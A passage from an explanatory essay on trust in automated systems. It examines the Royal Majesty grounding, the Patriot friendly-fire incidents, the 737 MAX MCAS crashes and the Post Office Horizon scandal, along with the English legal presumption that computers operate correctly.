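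After use, answers to this statement correlated with answers to one about understanding the system's design and mechanisms. Similarly, the signallers who said they understood ARS had more faith in it. People who understand a machine may have good reason to excuse some of its errors. But both findings would also appear if people felt they understood a machine because they were comfortable with it, and neither study tested what people actually knew.

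None of these questionnaires separates the two attitudes, and rewording the statements is unlikely to help as long as people only say how far they agree. Researchers would do better to ask specific questions, such as when an operator last checked the system against something independent of it, what she found, and what would make her take over. Kelly and colleagues similarly recommend, though for a different purpose, that trainers test whether controllers understand a new tool instead of assuming that they do after a few days' course.

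The details have to be ones Martin could not find in the manual. A researcher might ask both operators whether the pump is working as well as it did when they started, and how they know. Ruth could describe what she has seen at the gauge on the basin wall, while Martin would have to go and look at it before he could answer.

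## Accident investigations and the Post Office Horizon case

Accident investigators ask which instruments people looked at, what the instruments showed, and what else people could have checked. These questions are more specific than those in a questionnaire.

### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On 10 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground on a shoal east of Nantucket Island, on its way from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board. Nobody was hurt, but repairs and lost business cost about $7 million. The ship was 17 miles west of where its officers thought it was. The official account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

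The autopilot steered by positions that a GPS receiver calculated from satellite signals. Less than an hour after the ship left Bermuda, the cable to the receiver's antenna came loose. The receiver then switched, as its makers intended, to dead reckoning, which estimated each new position from the last known one and the ship's speed and heading. These estimates did not account for wind or current, and over the next 33 hours or so an east-north-easterly wind and sea pushed the ship off course.

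The receiver chirped for one second when it switched to dead reckoning, and from then on displayed "DR" and "SOL" in small letters. It was in the chart room, behind the console where the officers spent most of their watch, and the installer had not used its connection for a louder external alarm. The receiver also marked the data it sent to the autopilot as invalid, but the autopilot's makers had not programmed the autopilot to check for that mark. They expected a GPS receiver without satellites to send blanks or stop sending, and nobody had told them that this one would switch to dead reckoning.

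The autopilot had an alarm for bad positions, which sounded if the receiver's position differed by more than 200 metres from the autopilot's own dead-reckoning estimate. After the cable failed, the receiver also estimated its position by dead reckoning, using the same speed and heading, so the two positions agreed however far the ship drifted.

The cable failed, but the receiver and the autopilot each worked as designed. The combination still did not meet the needs of the voyage. The Board faulted the autopilot's makers, who had claimed that it was compatible with a data standard that included the invalid mark.

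The officers assumed that a GPS failure would be obvious, and their experience with a different fault gave them some reason to. They had seen "DR" on the receiver before, when interference or tall structures weakened the signal, and the map on the radar screen had then jumped about and the position alarm had usually sounded. On this voyage the map was steady and the alarm silent, and the Board thinks this probably convinced them that the positions were good.

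The officers could have checked the GPS position against Loran-C, a land-based radio navigation system that was accurate near the coast. The chief officer testified that he compared the two systems at 17:00 and 18:00 on the day of the grounding and found them about a mile apart. If the drift was steady, they should have differed by about 14 miles by then, and the Board concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking. The master required his officers to plot the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, but they copied the positions from the GPS receiver, so the plots could not reveal that it was wrong. The depth alarm did not warn them either, because someone had left it at zero, the harbour setting. At its usual setting of three metres, it might have warned them as much as 40 minutes before the ship struck.

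During the last hours the officers also met evidence that did not come from any of this equipment:

| Time | What happened | What the officer on watch did |
|---|---|---|
| 18:45 | A target appeared on the radar where the chief officer expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes; it was probably another buoy, far to the west | Took it for the right buoy, although glare kept him from seeing it |
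| From about 20:30 | Lookouts reported a yellow light, then several high red lights, later identified as lights on Nantucket | The second officer acknowledged the reports and did nothing |
| About 21:45 | The master asked about the next buoy, which nobody had seen | The second officer said that he had seen it |
| Soon after 22:10 | A lookout reported blue and white water straight ahead | The second officer acknowledged the report and did nothing |
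| 22:25 | The ship ran aground | |

The second officer later explained that he had reported seeing the buoy, though he had not, because he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and perhaps the radar had failed to show it. He used the GPS to explain away a sign that the GPS was wrong, which is close to what Nguyen calls deflecting a question.

The Board suggests that the officers may have thought a second source of position unnecessary because the GPS had been reliable for three and a half years. This could explain the chief officer's trust, since he had spent 30 of the previous 36 months on board, but the second officer had joined the ship less than six weeks before the grounding and had not seen that long record himself. Colleagues who already relied on the GPS had trained him on the job for three weeks, mostly in routine conditions, and he probably picked up their confidence in it.

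### Patriot missiles and friendly aircraft

The ship's officers had a day and a half to notice that something was wrong, but the Patriot crews who shot down a British Tornado and an American F-18 in Iraq in 2003 had very little time. According to the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, these two incidents made up 18 per cent (two of 11) of the system's engagements in that war. In a third incident, reported in Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*, a Patriot system tracked another American fighter, and the fighter's pilot bombed the radar.

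In 2004, the British Ministry of Defence published a summary of its own inquiry into the Tornado. As the aircraft descended towards its base, the Patriot's computer classified it as a missile that homes in on radars. The rules for recognising such missiles were very broad because they covered many types from around the world, and the Tornado's flight path matched them. The equipment that should have identified the aircraft as friendly was probably not working. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they followed the rules for self-defence.

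So the computer correctly applied its criteria to an aircraft that the designers had not meant those criteria to catch. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reached a similar conclusion about how crews operated the whole system. MIT Technology Review quotes its finding that the procedure was largely automatic and that operators "were trained to trust the system's software". The panel added that a heavy missile attack would require such a design. A crew that delays during such an attack may be killed. In Iraq, however, there were few missiles and many friendly aircraft, and the inquiry into the Tornado found that the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had waited.

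The operators trusted the system partly because of their training. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the officers controlling Patriot fire had trained for 12 years mainly against ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had atrophied. An officer who can no longer keep track of aircraft himself may know that the computer can misclassify them, but he has no independent way to judge whether it has done so in a particular case.

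Others in the armed forces had evidence against the assumption. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*, the Defense Science Board called the problem behind the incidents "not exactly a surprise" and wondered why nobody had had the resolve to fix it. That knowledge was of little use to a crew that saw a missile symbol on the screen and had one minute to respond.

SpaceNews reports that the Defense Science Board panel thought the Patriot system had too much autonomy and wanted soldiers to play a greater part in choosing targets. By itself, this change would have added a person who could only agree with the computer. The Army Research Laboratory's team made a more promising recommendation, described in Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*, which was to give operators effective control and reexamine how much expertise they need. In CNAS's *Patriot Wars*, a later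 study of the shootdowns, John Hawley likewise attributes them to both human and machine failures. The board's full report is classified, so outsiders cannot check how it weighed the human failures against the machine failures.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Patriot operators knew that their system classified targets automatically, but when a Boeing 737 MAX of the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed in October 2018, its pilots had probably never heard of the software that was pushing its nose down. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019. The two accidents killed 346 people.

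The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and in some manoeuvres they tended to lift the nose. Boeing added software called MCAS, which moved the tailplane to push the nose down when a sensor showed the aircraft meeting the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On the Lion Air and Ethiopian Airlines flights that crashed, that sensor gave a false reading, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly. Indonesia's accident investigators found in their 2019 final report that the Lion Air sensor had left a repair shop miscalibrated by about 21 degrees.

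MCAS responded to the faulty sensors as Boeing had designed it to, and that design allowed one wrong reading to move the tailplane repeatedly. The alert that showed when the two sensors disagreed did not work as designed. Boeing had meant every 737 MAX to have it, but because of a software mistake it worked only on aircraft with an optional display. Boeing discovered this in 2017 and did not tell the airlines until after the first crash. An airline that relied on the manual's description of this alert was in Martin's position, with a manual that was wrong.

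Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, with the agreement of the US Federal Aviation Administration. The Lion Air pilots could therefore neither trust nor distrust MCAS, and could only assume that the aircraft would behave like the 737s they knew.

Boeing in turn assumed that pilots would respond as its design required. If MCAS acted wrongly, it expected them to recognise a tailplane moving by itself, a fault for which they had a standard procedure, and deal with it within seconds. The National Transportation Safety Board reported in September 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests of pilots' reactions had not reproduced the other warnings that a false sensor reading sets off. In the real cockpit the control column shook and the instruments showed conflicting speeds and altitudes, and the pilots had to work out which problem to deal with first.

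On the evening before the Lion Air crash, different pilots had the same fault on the same aircraft and responded roughly as Boeing expected. They switched off the motor that moved the tailplane and flew on to Jakarta. In their written report to the engineers, they did not mention that the control column had shaken or that they had switched off the motor. Nobody told the next crew that the aircraft had just had this failure.

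After the first crash, Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration reminded pilots of the procedure. The Ethiopian crew used the switches, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the tailplane back by hand. Data from the flight recorder suggest that they turned the motor on again, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more.

### Working back from an accident

Investigators can trace how an assumption led to a particular accident. On the Royal Majesty, for example, the Loran-C receiver showed the correct position where the ship ran aground, so an officer who checked it would have seen the error. But nobody investigated the voyages on which the ship's officers relied on GPS and reached Boston safely.

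Suppose, using invented figures, that in 90 out of 100 groundings the officers had not compared their two receivers. If officers skip the comparison on half of all voyages, the voyages on which they skip it end in grounding nine times as often as the others. If they skip it on 90 per cent of all voyages, the risk is the same whether they skip it or not. An investigator who studies only groundings cannot tell which is the case, because they don't show how often officers skip the comparison on all voyages. For the same reason, accident files cannot establish whether complacency is common, or how much attention the operators' other work deserved.

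Hindsight is another difficulty, because the red lights off the ship's side seem unmistakable to anyone who knows they were on Nantucket. The Board tried to allow for this in at least one instance. At about 20:42, a fishing boat radioed a cruise ship, giving a position about 17 miles from where the second officer thought he was. The Board considered it reasonable that he did not respond, because the calls in English conveyed no urgency and came amid conversation in Portuguese.

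What people believed at the time is harder to establish than what they did. The Royal Majesty's officers gave evidence when their jobs were at stake, and the cruise line later let the second officer go. The Board wrote only that the officers "may have believed" the GPS to be reliable enough. The pilots of both 737 MAX aircraft died, so investigators had to work from the recorders. In 2022 the Ethiopian investigators attributed their aircraft's false sensor readings to an electrical fault, while the US National Transportation Safety Board thought an object, most likely a bird, had hit the sensor. The US investigators also complained that the Ethiopian report gave too little attention to the crew's performance. A pilot's assumptions leave much less evidence than a sensor does, and official bodies with the same data could not agree even on why the sensor had failed.

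### Horizon and the sub-postmasters

In the Horizon case, the Post Office assumed that its accounting system performed as designed, while sub-postmasters had the experience of using it. Sub-postmasters run most British post offices. They are self-employed, and their contracts made them responsible for money missing from their branches. From 1999 the Post Office gave them Horizon, which was made by the technology company Fujitsu and often showed shortfalls that did not exist. Lloyd reports in *Post Office scandal* that around 1,000 people were wrongly prosecuted. Some went to prison, some lost everything they owned, and some killed themselves.

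Horizon departed from its specification, since any accounting system should record each transaction only once. In 2019 the High Court found, in a case brought by Alan Bates and other sub-postmasters, that errors in the software could create false shortfalls. One error could make a transfer of money within a branch appear twice. The court also found that Fujitsu's staff could change a branch's accounts remotely, which the Post Office had denied.

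The sub-postmasters were the operators, and many of them did what Ruth does. They counted the cash, saw that it did not match the screen and telephoned the helpline. The Post Office took Horizon's figures as correct and treated the complaints as excuses for theft or carelessness. It also had much more evidence than any one sub-postmaster, because it received reports from branches all over the country and could have compared them. Many sub-postmasters remember helpline staff telling them that nobody else had such a problem.

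Even a very reliable system could have led to the prosecution of innocent people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 branches balance their accounts every week and the software shows a false shortfall once in 100,000 balances. That makes about five false shortfalls in 520,000 balances a year. If thefts cause another 15, a quarter of the sub-postmasters with reported shortfalls are innocent. A prosecutor could truthfully tell the jury that Horizon is right 99,999 times in 100,000, and the jury might easily mistake this for the chance that the defendant is guilty. To judge that chance, the jury needs to know how many of the shortfalls that come to court result from theft and how many from software, which can't be worked out from the system's general reliability alone.

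### The presumption that a computer was working

English law made the Post Office's assumption easier to maintain. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) states that courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. Mason (2025), in *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, describes this as a rebuttable presumption of common law, meaning that it was made by judges and a defendant can overturn it with evidence.

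Courts had long presumed that mechanical instruments were in working order, so nobody had to prove, for example, that a clock was right. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 was stricter about computers. It required anyone who relied on a computer's records to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the records. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on changes to the law, recommended repealing the section. It thought the requirement was hard to meet as computers grew more complicated, and that the ordinary presumption would be enough. Parliament repealed the section in the Youth Justice and Criminal Evidence Act 1999, the year in which the Post Office began to install Horizon. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* argues that the Law Commission's conclusions were wrong from the start.

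A rule of this kind makes trust as assumption a legal default. Like informal trust, it saves people from having to check systems that usually work. It also works tolerably well where a defendant can find out about faults. Sub-postmasters could not, because Fujitsu and the Post Office held the records of Horizon's errors, and defendants who needed evidence to the contrary had to ask their accuser for it.

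It is less clear how much the presumption itself contributed. According to Boing Boing's *Courts in UK may stop treating computer data as legally infallible* (2024), which is not a legal authority, lawyers apparently did not invoke it in the Horizon cases, but it still affected those cases. A prosecutor who can expect the court to accept a computer's figures has little reason to investigate them. When the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, it blamed the Post Office's failures to investigate and to disclose what it knew. The court said that the Post Office had treated a shortfall on Horizon as a real loss and had in effect left the accused to prove that there was none.

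A different rule of evidence might not have saved the sub-postmasters if the main fault was concealment. The ministry itself cautions that new rules would not deal with deliberate failures to disclose evidence, according to Legal Cheek's *Government considers ending ‘computer is right’ rule following Horizon scandal* (2025). The ministry also notes that reform could affect the speed of prosecutions, since so many now involve digital evidence. Still, if the Post Office had been obliged to show that Horizon was working, it would at least have had to ask Fujitsu about known errors before each trial, and a named person would have had to answer.

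A return to section 69 would not solve the problem either. *Probable Futures submission in response to call for evidence*, written by academics for the ministry's review, calls both the old section and the presumption outdated because the police and courts now use artificial intelligence that gives probabilistic results. It mentions systems that identify suspects from their faces or other physical features, and others that write witness statements. Suppose that a face-matching program picks the right person 95 times in 100, as its makers specified. It is then working properly even when it picks the wrong person, so a court needs to know how likely the match is to be right as well as whether the computer was operating correctly.

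The ministry collected evidence on reform from January to April 2025. In September 2026 it still listed its call for evidence as closed, the label the government uses before it publishes a response, so the presumption apparently still applies. Lloyd reports that the government has paid more than £1.7 billion in redress to 14,000 people.

The public inquiry into Horizon has not finished either. Its chair, Sir Wyn Williams, published the first volume of his report in July 2025, on the harm to sub-postmasters and the attempts to compensate them. Williams (2026), in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*, says the other five volumes, which follow events from the beginnings of Horizon, will appear together and were still some months away in July 2026. He must first give the people and institutions he criticises a chance to respond. His full account of what people at the Post Office and Fujitsu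 knew about the system's faults, and when, has not yet been published.
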